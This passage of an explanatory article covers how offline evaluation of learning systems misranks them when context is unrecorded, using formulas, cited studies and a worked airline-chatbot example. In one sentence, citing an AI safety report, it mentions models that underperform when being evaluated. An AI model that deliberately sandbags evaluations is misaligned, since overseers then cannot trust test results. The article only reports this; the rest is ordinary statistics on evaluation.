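# Comparing learning systems offline when part of the context is unobserved

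## What an offline test sees and what it leaves out

A learning system is a computer program that derives its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that someone wrote out. Chatbots, driving software, credit-scoring models and the product recommenders on shopping sites are all learning systems. An organisation choosing between several of them (the candidate systems) usually starts with an offline evaluation, which scores each one on stored data without letting it affect real users.

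The right output often depends on facts nobody recorded, such as why a person asked a question or what a specialist noticed during an interview. Two cases can therefore look identical in the data but call for different outputs. As a result, a score that summarizes the data correctly can still be a poor guide to how well a system works in use. The worst result is a ranking reversal, in which the system that scores higher offline does worse in use.

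### From stored inputs to a ranking

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI developer Anthropic, describes the simplest evaluation as giving an AI system an input and applying grading logic to its output. In practice, an evaluator collects anywhere from a few dozen to many thousands of inputs, taken from logs of past use or written for the test, and decides what counts as success on each. The criterion may be a reference answer, a program that checks the result, or written instructions for a human or machine judge. Every candidate receives the same inputs. The grader scores each output, and the evaluator ranks the candidates by their average scores. If system A passes 820 of 1,000 stored questions and system B passes 790, A ranks first. Anthropic runs several attempts per task because a language model's output varies between runs.

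*Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, explains that in an offline test the evaluator collects the data before the system produces any recommendations, and no user ever receives them, whereas in a live test the feedback comes afterwards from users who did. An offline score therefore doesn't measure how the intended recipients would have reacted. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) adds that stored data usually fail to represent future data, and that an offline test has no access to measures such as reading time or click-through rate.

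Evaluators accept these gaps because live tests are slow and expensive. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes the usual practice as a funnel, in which offline estimates eliminate most candidates and the few that remain go on to a live experiment, which may need weeks and millions of users to detect a small effect. The live experiment can reveal a bad system that scored well offline, but not a good system that scored badly, because that system is never tested live.

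The resulting errors vary considerably in size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between pre-deployment tests and real-world performance. One study it cites found that language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Missing context is only one cause of that gap. The report also attributes it to test questions that models can answer using shortcuts, and to models that underperform when evaluated.

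### Observed context, hidden context and the mix

The observed context, x, is all the information about a case that is recorded and available to the system and the test. The hidden context, u, consists of the facts that affect which output is acceptable but are missing from the record. Together they make up the full context of real use, (x, u). An output is acceptable if it serves its purpose in the full context, and a case may have several acceptable outputs.

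*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a study of chatbot testing, opens with the question "Is coffee good for you?" The question is the observed context x, and whether the person has high blood pressure is part of the unobserved context u. A favorable reply about antioxidants and alertness may serve one person well and be unacceptable for another who typed the same words.

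In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) trained networks to drive by imitating people. They pointed out that the camera image at an intersection is not enough to predict whether the car should turn left, turn right or go straight, because the driver's action also depends on an internal state, including the intended destination. They quote an earlier researcher, Pomerleau, whose network could output two widely different directions at a fork, so the steering swung between them.

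The third example is a loan file, which contains the applicant's income, debts and payment history but omits what the loan officer learned by talking with the applicant. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, call such knowledge "soft", meaning that it is hard to summarize fully in a number and that its meaning depends on who gathered it and how.

The term itself is fairly old. Widmer and Kubat, in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, used it in the 1990s for whatever makes "mild weather" mean one thing in Siberia and another in Central Africa. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, apply it to chatbots that learn from human ratings, where it covers any information that affects a rating but is not an input to the model that learns from the ratings. (They write z for hidden context and keep u for utility.)

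How much a missing fact matters depends partly on how common each possibility is. The context mix, P(u|x), gives the frequency of each hidden context among cases with the same observed context. For an output y, the share of those cases in which y is acceptable is

share(y given x) = Σ_u P(u|x) · a(x, u, y),

where a(x, u, y) equals 1 if y is acceptable in the full context (x, u) and 0 if it is not. Suppose that 30% of the people who ask about coffee have high blood pressure. A reply that only praises coffee is then acceptable in 70% of cases. A reply that adds a sentence of caution for people with high blood pressure might suit everyone, and for that reply the missing fact does no harm. The junction offers no such compromise, since a car can only go one way.

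The formula counts every failure equally, which is often too crude. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly, perhaps 80%, from high-income families. Most feedback favours leaving out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, while the poorer students lose information they need to afford college. Where the stakes differ this much, the formula should use a graded value instead of 0 or 1.

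### Who holds the missing fact

Someone may know the hidden context even though the record omits it. It helps to ask who knows it, and whether asking or measuring could supply it before the system has to act.

| Holder | Example | Can the system get it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| The user | High blood pressure; the passenger's destination | Usually, by asking |
| An expert | The loan officer's impression of an applicant | Partly |
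| The place of use | Local rules; what counts as mild weather there | Usually, by looking it up or measuring |
| Nobody yet | The blood pressure of someone who has never had it checked | Only after a new measurement |

Facts that the user holds are the easiest to picture. Malaviya and colleagues write them as follow-up questions with answers ("Do you have hypertension?" "Yes."). The questions range from the user's expertise, age and location to the length and format of the answer they want. Giving the judges these facts could change which of two models won. Codevilla and colleagues did something similar for driving when they gave the network a command, such as "turn right at the next intersection", as an extra input, which moved a fact from u into x in the notation used here.

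An expert's knowledge is harder to transfer. Liberti and Petersen point out that a lender can produce records showing that a borrower paid bills on time, but cannot fully document that the borrower is honest. The bank could ask its officers to rate honesty from one to five, but one officer's three need not match another's. Officers also often discover which part of an earlier conversation was useful only when a decision comes up, so they could not have known what to write down. Some of this knowledge can still be compressed. Nineteenth-century American credit agencies turned local facts and rumours about merchants into two ratings, one for wealth and one for general credit, and distant sellers found them good enough to trade on.

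A system in use can lack access to facts that are measurable. Widmer and Kubat describe a program that moved work between computers in a cluster. It had access only to the lengths of the processor and disk queues. What a given queue length meant depended on how often the current work used the disk and how much memory it needed, both of which could have been logged.

### Label errors, chance and changing inputs

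Grading errors and randomness, as well as hidden context, can pair the same input with different answers or produce a score that fails to carry over to live use. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance and were impossible to reproduce exactly. Of these problems, only the ambiguous descriptions were a case of missing context. After repairs, and with a less restrictive program around the model, the score was 95%.

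A labelling mistake is a recorded answer, or a grade, that would be wrong in any hidden context. Disagreement between annotators (the people who label the data) does not prove that one of them made a mistake. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that much of this disagreement is genuine, because tasks can be subjective or have several plausible answers. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tries to separate genuine disagreement from error by having annotators explain their labels and later judge whether the labels and explanations hold up. A label that its own annotator then rejects is probably an error. A rougher test is to look for any realistic user for whom the recorded answer would be right. If one exists, changing the label erases evidence about u. Missing context can also be mistaken for incompetence in the system being tested. An audit of the benchmark Terminal-Bench found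 that a task could ask for a script without naming a file path while the grader looked for it in one particular place. A system that fails for this reason lacked a fact that only the test's author knew.

Chance is the variation in outcomes that remains when the full context is fixed. Two borrowers may be alike in everything an officer could have learned, and one of them is later hit by a car. In the data, this looks just like hidden context, since the same x leads to different outcomes. Codevilla and colleagues concede that one could model a driver's choice at a junction as random, but object that this "misses the underlying causes". The distinction matters in practice because a passenger can supply the hidden context by telling the car where to go, but nobody can tell the bank about next year's accident.

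The technical terms for uncertainty are of limited help here because their definitions vary. Statisticians call uncertainty from chance aleatoric and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic, and they often describe the first as irreducible. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, shows that the boundary between the two depends on the definition used. Under one common definition, aleatoric uncertainty covers whatever no model could predict because the data lack the necessary features, so the coffee drinker's blood pressure would count as chance. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifier calibration, gives the more useful rule that collecting more cases does not reduce this kind of uncertainty, while measuring more features per case reduces it on average. A million more copies of the coffee question would show precisely how often each reply suits people, but not which reply suits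 the next person.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) uses a toy example to reach a related conclusion, that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on what data one can gather. A hidden fair coin fixes the label of every type-1 case, but all the data come from type 0, where each label is a separate coin flip. No amount of type-0 data gives any information about the hidden coin, but a single type-1 case reveals it. The coffee question is harder in one respect, because the hidden coin is flipped once for all type-1 cases while blood pressure differs from person to person, so someone has to ask each time.

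If a chatbot starts to receive more questions about coffee and fewer about tax, the frequency of x has changed, but P(u|x) and the acceptable outputs for each full context may be the same as before. The evaluator can detect this change by comparing old and new inputs, and can correct for it by giving the coffee questions more weight, provided the old data contain enough of them. Now suppose the wording of the questions stays the same, but the people asking them grow older and more of them have high blood pressure. The best single reply may then be different, and the evaluator can't detect this by inspecting the inputs. This is a concept shift, a change between two settings in how outcomes relate to the observed context.

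### Confounding, and what a randomised trial adds

Many records contain actions and their results instead of reference answers, and missing facts in these records can also hide confounding. Confounding occurs when some factor influences both the choice of action and its result, which makes a comparison of recorded results misleading. Suppose a bank finds that customers with large loans repaid more reliably than customers with small ones. Its officers may have given the large loans to people who impressed them in conversation and who would have repaid a loan of any size. A system that learned from this record to favour large loans would do badly with other customers.

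Hidden context confounds a comparison only if it influenced the earlier decision, directly or through something related to it. If a program chose the loan sizes from the file alone, the officer's impressions could not have affected which of the applicants with identical files got larger loans. The impressions would still be missing from the data and would still matter for who repays, but comparing large and small loans among those applicants would be fair on average.

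A randomised trial, usually called an A/B test in industry, achieves that fairness by assigning systems to live cases at random. Because the assignment doesn't depend on blood pressure or destination, both groups contain on average the same mix of hidden contexts, even if nobody knows what those contexts are. People also respond in their actual situations, so the outcome reflects the full context as far as the chosen measure captures it. In *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020) report that about two-thirds of promising ideas at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft failed to improve the measure they targeted, and that the failure rate in search engines was 80 to 90%. They also note that detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users.

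A live A/B test can pick the wrong system, and Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, show that it can even do so more often than an offline evaluation. An A/B test measures each system on different users, so the errors in the two estimates are independent. An offline test uses the same stored data for both systems, so their errors tend to move together and partly cancel when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. This reduces sampling noise, but if missing context biases the stored data towards one system, adding more cases of the same kind does not remove the bias.

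## How a test can rank two systems in the wrong order

Suppose an airline is choosing between two chatbots for its help page. Many customers type the same question, "Can I cancel my booking for free?", and the right answer depends on their ticket type, which is missing from both the chatbot's input and the test data. Customers with a flexible ticket can cancel for free, but those with a basic ticket can't. System A always answers yes. System C answers that it depends on the ticket and explains how to look up the ticket type.

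A's answer is acceptable for every customer with a flexible ticket (context 1) and for none with a basic ticket (context 2). C's answer works for 55% of customers in each group, because the other 45% give up before they find their ticket type. In the test data, 60% of the customers who asked had flexible tickets. With these hypothetical numbers, a test can rank the two systems in the wrong order even if every answer is graded correctly.

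### How the gap depends on the context mix

The value of a system f in a setting e (the test, say, or next year's customers) is the share of cases in which its output is acceptable:

V_e(f) = Σ_x P_e(x) Σ_u P_e(u|x) · r(x, u, f(x)).

The inner sum is the earlier formula for the share of acceptable cases on one input, with r (again 1 or 0) in place of a. The outer sum averages those shares over all inputs, weighting each by its frequency P_e(x) in that setting. For C, r depends on the customer's patience as well as the ticket, so the figure of 0.55 is the average of r over patient and impatient customers with the same ticket.

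If p is the proportion of flexible tickets among the customers who ask about cancellation, A's value on that question is p and C's is 0.55. A's lead is therefore

V_e(A) − V_e(C) = p · (1 − 0.55) + (1 − p) · (0 − 0.55) = p − 0.55.

| Answer | Flexible ticket | Basic ticket | Test (60% flexible) | Real use (45% flexible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Yes" | 100% | 0% | 60% | 45% |
| C: "It depends" | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
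| Opposite of A: "No" | 0% | 100% | 40% | 55% |

A leads by 5 points in the test. In real use, the two systems tie if 55% of customers have flexible tickets, and C leads by 10 points if only 45% do. The ranking can change even when both systems and the airline's rules stay the same, for example if the airline has sold more basic tickets since it collected the test data.

A change in the mix can reverse the ranking on an input only if each system is better in at least one context. A is 45 points better than C for flexible tickets and 55 points worse for basic ones, so their ranking depends on the mix. If C were instead compared with a chatbot that gave the same advice more clearly and satisfied 65% of customers with either ticket, C would rank lower under every mix, and the airline could choose without knowing the mix.

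The effect on the whole comparison also depends on how common the question is. If cancellation makes up 10% of all questions, the change from +5 to −10 moves the overall gap by 1.5 points, which is too little to reverse a clear lead on the other questions. But a hidden fact rarely affects only one question. The ticket type also matters for refunds, seat changes and baggage, and if the gaps on those questions shift in the same direction, the effects add up.

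### Why the mix can change unnoticed

The inner sum in the formula closely resembles an expression from statistics. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber et al., 2023) writes the distribution of outcomes for a given x as an average over unrecorded variables, weighted by how often each of their values occurs with that x. If these weights change, the distribution of outcomes for a given x can change too, which is called concept shift, even if every cause still has the same effect.

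Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for hidden confounding in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*. In their medical example, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. A change in the share of severe cases can therefore change the recorded link between treatment and recovery, even though the treatment works as before at each level of severity. The average result of giving everyone the treatment can also change, because it is an average over severity. So even a randomised trial settles the comparison only for the mix of patients who took part in it.

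A hidden factor often influences the inputs as well. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Shift Happens* that a single change in such a factor can alter both the frequency of the inputs and the outcomes for a given input. An evaluator who corrects for new inputs by reweighting the old ones can then make the estimate worse. Suppose cancellation makes up 10% of the test questions, so A's 5-point lead there adds 0.5 points to its overall score relative to C. The airline then attracts more bargain hunters, who ask about cancellation more often and mostly hold basic tickets. Cancellation now makes up 20% of questions, so the evaluator doubles its weight, which raises A's estimated gain to 1 point. In fact, only 45% of the people now asking have flexible tickets, and the question lowers A's overall score relative to C by 2 points.

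In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome rose with the input within every setting, but a linear model fitted to the pooled data predicted that it would fall, because the hidden factor differed between settings. Training methods designed to cope with new settings gave similar results. Adding a variable that carried information about the hidden factor improved the predictions.

### Scoring against one recorded answer

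The scores so far have counted whether an answer suited the customer, but many tests instead compare each output with one recorded answer. Suppose the airline's stored cases come from human agents who could look up the booking and always replied "yes" or "no". A matches 60% of those replies. C matches none and scores zero, although its answer would have worked for 55% of the customers. Changing the mix of tickets would not raise C's score, because it scores zero on both kinds. If the airline merges the replies into a single majority answer, the reference becomes "yes" for everyone and A scores 100%.

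*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar gap in a test question about whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read the word as an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may know it as a wartime slur. In an experiment on synthetic data, scoring against only one answer understated a language model's performance, and the error grew with the share of questions that had several correct answers.

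Their remedy is to accept any response that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. That makes sense if users would be content with any of those interpretations. It is too lenient for the airline, because "yes" and "no" are each right for some tickets. Either answer would score 100%, even though many customers would get the wrong answer.

An evaluator also cannot always recover the missing information from the recorded choices. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study how to choose a language model to grade other models' outputs. When raters must pick one label even though they find several reasonable, infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion fit the same recorded labels. In one comparison of eight models on judging toxicity, the best model ranked second worst when evaluators used the forced choices.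 It was "best" under an assumption about which other labels the raters would have accepted, which the dataset didn't record. The comparison therefore shows how severe a reversal can be under that assumption, but gives little evidence of how often reversals occur. The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters when to use it.

If people compared two answers instead, C would not score zero, but the ranking could still be wrong. Suppose customers with flexible tickets prefer A's direct "yes", and customers with basic tickets, for whom that answer is wrong, prefer C's advice. A then wins most comparisons whenever more than 50% of tickets are flexible. But when the share is between 50% and 55%, C satisfies more customers, even if the test and real use have the same mix of tickets. The ranking is wrong because a comparison records which answer a customer preferred but not how much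 the difference mattered. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons of this kind are not enough to order the options by their average value across hidden contexts.

### The accuracy ceiling

With the test's mix, a flat "yes" is acceptable in 60% of cases, "it depends" in 55% and a flat "no" in 40%. A system that has to give everyone the same one of these answers cannot exceed 60%. Picking among them at random doesn't help, because that only averages their scores. A chatbot with access to the booking could answer "yes" to customers with flexible tickets and "no" to the others and reach 100%, so knowing the ticket type raises the best possible score by 40 points.

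For a whole test, the ceiling is

Σ_x P_e(x) · max_y Σ_u P_e(u|x) · r(x, u, y),

where the maximum is over the outputs y that a system could give. It depends on both the mix and the available outputs. If 45% of tickets are flexible, the best of the three fixed answers reaches only 55%. A fourth answer that stated both rules and showed where the ticket type appears might do better than any of them, so the ceiling is not a permanent property of the question.

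Predictions of numbers have a similar limit. A model that receives only part of the context must make the same prediction for any two cases that look alike in that part, so its average squared error cannot fall below the variance of the outcomes among such cases. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2025) predicts how efficiently Google's computing clusters run. Its model reads long text descriptions of the clusters, including details that are hard to fit into a table, and its squared error was up to 100 times lower than that of methods using tables. The two approaches differed in more than their inputs, however, so the added information may not explain the whole improvement.

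Recording more facts doesn't always improve the best possible predictions by much. In a large prediction contest, hundreds of researchers tried to predict the school grades of 15-year-olds from 12,942 features collected between birth and age nine. The best entry explained only 19% of the variance in new cases. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why (*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, 2023). One boy, Charles, reported a grade average of 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15. He had spent that term attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. The interviews didn't reveal a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Some of the missing facts, like Charles's schooling in the basement, arose after age nine, so a better questionnaire at that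 age couldn't have captured them.

Even if an airline's new chatbot can look up a customer's ticket type in real use, it can't learn how to use that information from old records that omit it. Suppose the airline trains the chatbot to imitate its agents' old replies, 60% of which were "yes". Perhaps 60% of the customers had flexible tickets and the agents said "yes" only to them. The records would look the same if 40% had flexible tickets and the agents said "no" only to them. If the agents actually followed the first rule, a chatbot that learned the second would give every customer the wrong answer.

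Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) prove a general result of this kind in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*. The same expert data can fit both the best policy and the worst if the mix of contexts behind the records is unknown, there are at least as many contexts as actions, and the hidden context affects only how good an action is, not what happens next. In the airline's case, knowing that 60% of the old tickets were flexible would rule out the perverse rule, which would have produced only 40% "yes". If the split were even, both rules would still fit. Anyone who understands tickets can dismiss the perverse rule, but a doctor's unexplained choices between two drugs may be much harder to interpret.

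### Why more test cases leave the reversal in place

Random variation in the sample can also put the wrong system ahead, and a larger test reduces that risk. With 100 cancellation cases from the test's mix, A's measured lead would fall between about −9 and +19 points in 95% of tests. With 1,000 cases the range narrows to about +1 to +9, and with 10,000 to about +3.6 to +6.4. All three ranges centre on +5, but C leads by 10 points in real use. With 100 cases, chance would put C ahead in about one test in five. With 1,000 cases that happens in about 1% of tests, and with 10,000 almost never, so more data makes the airline more confident in the wrong choice.

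*Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (2020) compared an ideal "oracle" recommender with one that recommends popular items, using simulated tests. The tests usually ranked the oracle higher, but in several cases they reliably ranked the popular-item recommender higher, possibly because the records favoured popular items.

The variance of the outcomes shows what sampling can and cannot reveal. Let Y equal 1 if an answer is acceptable and 0 if it is not, and let U be the hidden context of a randomly chosen case. Then

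Var(Y|x) = E[Var(Y|x,U) | x] + Var(E[Y|x,U] | x).

The term E[Var(Y|x,U) | x] is the variance among cases with the same hidden context, averaged over the contexts. The term Var(E[Y|x,U] | x) measures how much the success rate differs between contexts.

When U is the ticket type, A's answer always succeeds for flexible tickets and always fails for basic ones. Its variance within each context is therefore 0, and its total variance of 0.24 comes entirely from differences between contexts. C succeeds 55% of the time for both tickets, so its variance between contexts is 0 and its total variance of 0.2475 lies entirely within them. An evaluator who doesn't know the ticket types can estimate only the totals, which are nearly equal, yet only A's score depends on the mix of tickets. The sampling variance of each average score is the total variance divided by the number of cases, so a larger test reduces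 it but doesn't show how much of it came from the ticket type.

The variance between contexts is also, as Gruber and colleagues point out, the average squared error from using one overall success rate for everyone when each context has its own. They warn that the total variance can understate the uncertainty for some people. Suppose an answer succeeds for 90% of users in one group and 50% in a second group of equal size. The overall success rate is 70%, with a variance of 0.21, but the variance in the second group is 0.25. Reporting only the overall figure makes the answer look more dependable than it is for that group.

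The split also depends on what U includes. If U includes the customer's patience as well as the ticket, and patience fully determines whether C's advice works, then all of C's variance moves from within contexts to between them. C would stay at 55% if the airline's ticket sales changed, but might not if its customers became more or less patient.

### When the offline ranking holds

Missing context does not distort the ranking if the test and real use have the same distribution of inputs, P(x), and the same mix of contexts for each input, P(u|x), and if the evaluator scores every output by its acceptability in the full context. Every term in the value formula is then the same in both settings, so each system has the same value in the test as in use, and a large enough sample will rank the systems correctly.

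The evaluator can do this without knowing u. If the airline asked a representative sample of customers to judge both chatbots' answers to their own past questions, their verdicts would reflect their tickets even if nobody had recorded the ticket type. The human agents also knew the tickets, but their recorded replies don't show whether C's answer would have worked too.

These conditions are sufficient, but the airline can get the right ranking without them, because it only needs the correct sign of the gap. If P(x) stays the same, the gap between A and C on a given input changes by

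Σ_u [P_use(u|x) − P_test(u|x)] · [r(x, u, A(x)) − r(x, u, C(x))].

For the cancellation question, the proportion of flexible tickets falls by 0.15. A's advantage over C is +0.45 for flexible tickets and −0.55 for the other type, a difference of 1.00. The gap between A and C therefore changes by 0.15 × 1.00, or 15 points, which is three times A's lead in the test. A would have stayed ahead if the proportion of flexible tickets had fallen by less than 5 points. If A's advantage were the same for both ticket types, changing the mix would not affect the gap.

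Flawed scoring can also leave the order intact if it affects both systems alike. For comparisons between answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order matches the order by average value if the hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option, given a mild technical condition. The noise assumption fits A and C poorly, because the ticket fully determines the result for one and has no effect on the other, but it may fit two similar systems better.

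Sensitivity to hidden context can thus make a system's test score misleading without changing its rank. Suppose the airline had compared A with a chatbot that also always says "yes" but words it so unclearly that a tenth of the customers with flexible tickets misunderstand. In the test, A would score 60 and the other chatbot 54. With 45% flexible tickets, the scores would fall to 45 and 40.5, but A would still be better.

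## Checking whether hidden context matters in your data

The airline knew what its test data lacked, but more often evaluators only suspect that something is missing and have to find out whether it matters. The table lists five checks, roughly in order of effort.

| Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare old and new inputs | Inputs only | Any change that leaves the inputs as they were |
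| Have several people label the same input | A few days of labelling | Facts that all the labellers take for granted |
| Relabel a sample with fuller context | The missing facts for some cases | Facts that nobody thought to look up |
| Compare outcomes at matched inputs | Outcomes from two sites or periods | Hidden contexts that are equally common in both |
| Test whether past human decisions predict outcomes | Decisions and outcomes for many near-identical cases | Facts that the decision-makers didn't know or use |

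The order isn't fixed. An organisation that already has outcomes from two sites may find it cheaper to compare them than to hire labellers.

### What inputs alone can show

Comparing new inputs with old ones requires no labels, which makes it a popular way to monitor a system in use. It can detect a change in a hidden factor only if that factor also affects the inputs. By Bayes' rule,

P_e(u|x) = P(x|u) · P_e(u) / P_e(x),

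where P_e(u) is the share of all cases in setting e that have hidden context u. P(x|u) is how often such cases produce the input x, which in this example stays the same everywhere.

Suppose 75% of the airline's customers have flexible tickets, and customers with basic tickets are twice as likely to ask about cancellation. Then 60% of the people who ask have flexible tickets. If the flexible share of all customers falls to 62%, the share among those who ask falls to 45%, which is the change that put system C ahead in the earlier example. The only change in the inputs is that cancellation questions become about 10% more common, which an evaluator could easily attribute to the season. If both groups asked equally often, the inputs would not change at all.

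*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, November 2026) demonstrated this blind spot. The paper introduces a detector for TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts outcomes in a table from labelled example rows. The detector briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while still predicting a small labelled reference set correctly. If these two goals barely conflict, the new batch probably differs from the reference data.

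One experiment permuted the labels of ten datasets without changing the inputs, so that the model's old predictions no longer fitted. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. Detection was measured by the probability that the detector rates a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one, where 0.5 is chance. On nine of the ten datasets, this probability stayed within 0.03 of its value without a shift. On the tenth it rose from 0.57 to 0.79, but only because the sampling had slightly altered the inputs too. Permuting the labels is far harsher than most changes in practice, but a milder change to the labels alone would be no easier to detect, because no method that lacks labels can distinguish two settings whose inputs have the same distribution.

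Monitors of this kind also raise alarms when nothing is wrong. In another of the paper's experiments, 12 of 15 existing detectors raised an alarm essentially every time on an income dataset where the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points. The new detector raised no alarm there, but it raised false alarms on nearly every batch of some bank-marketing data. An alarm is therefore a good reason to collect some labels, but the lack of one is weak evidence that P(u|x) has stayed the same.

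### Labelling the same input more than once

Suppose the airline gives five employees 100 stored questions, without the bookings, and asks which of the candidates' answers would be acceptable. Questions they disagree on may lack context. To rule out mistakes, the airline can ask each employee what situation they had in mind, since a reply such as "a flexible ticket" identifies the hidden context.

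Agreement is harder to interpret, because employees who always travel on flexible tickets may all approve of "yes" without noticing that they have assumed the customer has one too. A four-to-one split also doesn't mean that 80% of customers have flexible tickets, because it reflects the employees' guesses rather than the actual share of customers with each ticket type.

The airline can avoid the guessing by relabelling some questions with fuller context. It could draw 200 stored questions at random. A grader would judge both candidates' answers from the question alone, then judge them again later with the booking visible. If the verdict on A's answer changes in 30 cases, the booking matters for about 15% of questions, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 20%. If no verdict changes, the airline can be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 1.5%.

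Some verdicts will change because graders are inconsistent. To measure this, the airline can have graders judge a second set of questions twice, with nothing added the second time. If 5% of those verdicts change, only about 10 of the 15 points are due to the booking. The airline should also record which system each change favours.

This check estimates the context mix and each system's success rate in each context, but someone has to guess which facts to look up. For example, a booking shows the ticket type, but not that the customer is asking because a relative has died, which the airline has a special rule for.

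### Comparing outcomes across sites or periods

An evaluator who can't identify the missing fact can still look for its effects. Suppose a system gives the same output for the same input at two sites of equal size, and the output is acceptable in 90% of cases at one site and 30% at the other. The overall rate is 60%, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each site's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.3, so the variance between sites is 0.3² = 0.09. By the variance identity given earlier, site accounts for 0.09/0.24, or 37.5%, of the total variance.

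If the difference is real and comes from hidden context, then hidden context explains at least 37.5% of the variance, because people within each site can differ in that context too. A share of zero doesn't rule out hidden context, because two sites with the same mix of tickets would have the same success rate no matter how much the ticket mattered. The comparison is most informative between sites or periods that plausibly differ, such as the months before and after a change in fares. Small samples inflate the share. With ten cases per site and no real difference, the calculated share would still average about 5%.

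To choose between systems, the evaluator needs to know how much their performance differs at each site. If a second system's output is acceptable in 55% of cases at both sites, the first system performs better overall only if at least 42% of future cases resemble those at the first site.

Identical inputs become rare once a record has more than a few fields. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, a 2023 study of census and traffic data, use a workaround. They train a classifier to tell which site a case came from, and use it to weight each input in proportion to

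p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the input's frequencies at the two sites. The weight is large only for inputs that are common at both. They then fit one prediction model per site to the weighted data, and a small decision tree to the difference between the two models' predictions. The branches of the tree describe the kinds of input for which the sites differ most. When they compared California with Puerto Rico on whether a person earned more than $50,000, college-educated people in business and education jobs stood out.

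This approach fails for inputs that occur at only one of the sites. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of concept shift is then undefined, because no data determine what the outcome would have been at the site where the input never occurs. Their alternative matches cases from one site mostly to nearby cases from the other and averages the difference in outcomes across pairs. An evaluator can estimate this from samples, but because the paired inputs are not identical, some of the difference in outcomes may come from the inputs.

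Liu and colleagues also examined 169 moves from one place or period to another in which a model's accuracy fell by more than 8 points. The main cause was concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, in 80% of them according to the paper's introduction and 87.2% according to its results section. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables caused these shifts, but they did not measure those variables.

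Their finding about rankings matters more for choosing a system. They compared each model's accuracy at the original site with its accuracy at the new one. When they artificially changed only age, accuracy at the original site explained 84% of the variance in accuracy at the new one. It explained only 19% between California and Puerto Rico, and 4% for traffic accidents in California and Oregon. In the last two cases, scores at the original site were a poor guide to which models would do well at the new one.

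Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, report a strong linear trend between accuracy in old and new settings, with a correlation of 0.81, which seems to contradict this. But they pooled 15 tasks, and some tasks are easy for every model in both settings while others are hard in both. Those differences would produce a trend even if the ranking of models within each task were unstable.

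The TableShift tasks are yes/no predictions, such as whether a household receives food stamps, with test cases from a new region, school or patient group. The accuracy of well-tuned models fell by between 1.25 points (income in a new region) and 34.5 points (pupils' answers at new schools). Gardner and colleagues chose only tasks where the fall was statistically significant, so the benchmark can't show how common such falls are.

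Reddy and colleagues used eight of these datasets to look for hidden confounding. They estimated how much knowing the setting reveals about the inputs, about the outcome, and about the outcome once the inputs are known. Every estimate was above zero, as one would expect if a hidden confounder differed between settings. But the sizes are not credible. For the last quantity, which measures concept shift, seven of the eight estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13, and nothing can reveal more than one bit about a yes/no outcome. At most, the estimates suggest that concept shift is present. They don't identify its cause, because the same pattern would appear if outcomes were merely recorded differently in different settings.

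When results differ between two sites, the most common innocent explanation to rule out is that the sites measure outcomes differently. One call centre may count a question as resolved when the customer closes the chat, while another waits for a survey response. A hospital may have no record of patients who return to a different hospital. Where people grade the outputs, the evaluator can take 100 cases from each site, hide where they came from, and have graders from both sites judge all 200. If the gap disappears, different grading standards caused it. If it remains, the cause is something else, which may still be a difference in what the sites record.

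Testing many inputs creates false alarms too. An evaluator who compares two identical sites on 100 inputs at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five apparent differences. Most of them will not reappear in a second sample.

### Proxies for the missing factor

Once a check has found a real difference, the evaluator can look for a proxy, a recordable variable that carries information about the hidden factor. Suppose the airline can't retrieve the ticket type but knows the price, and that 90% of flexible tickets are expensive while 90% of basic ones are cheap. The share of flexible tickets among customers who ask about cancellation is as follows.

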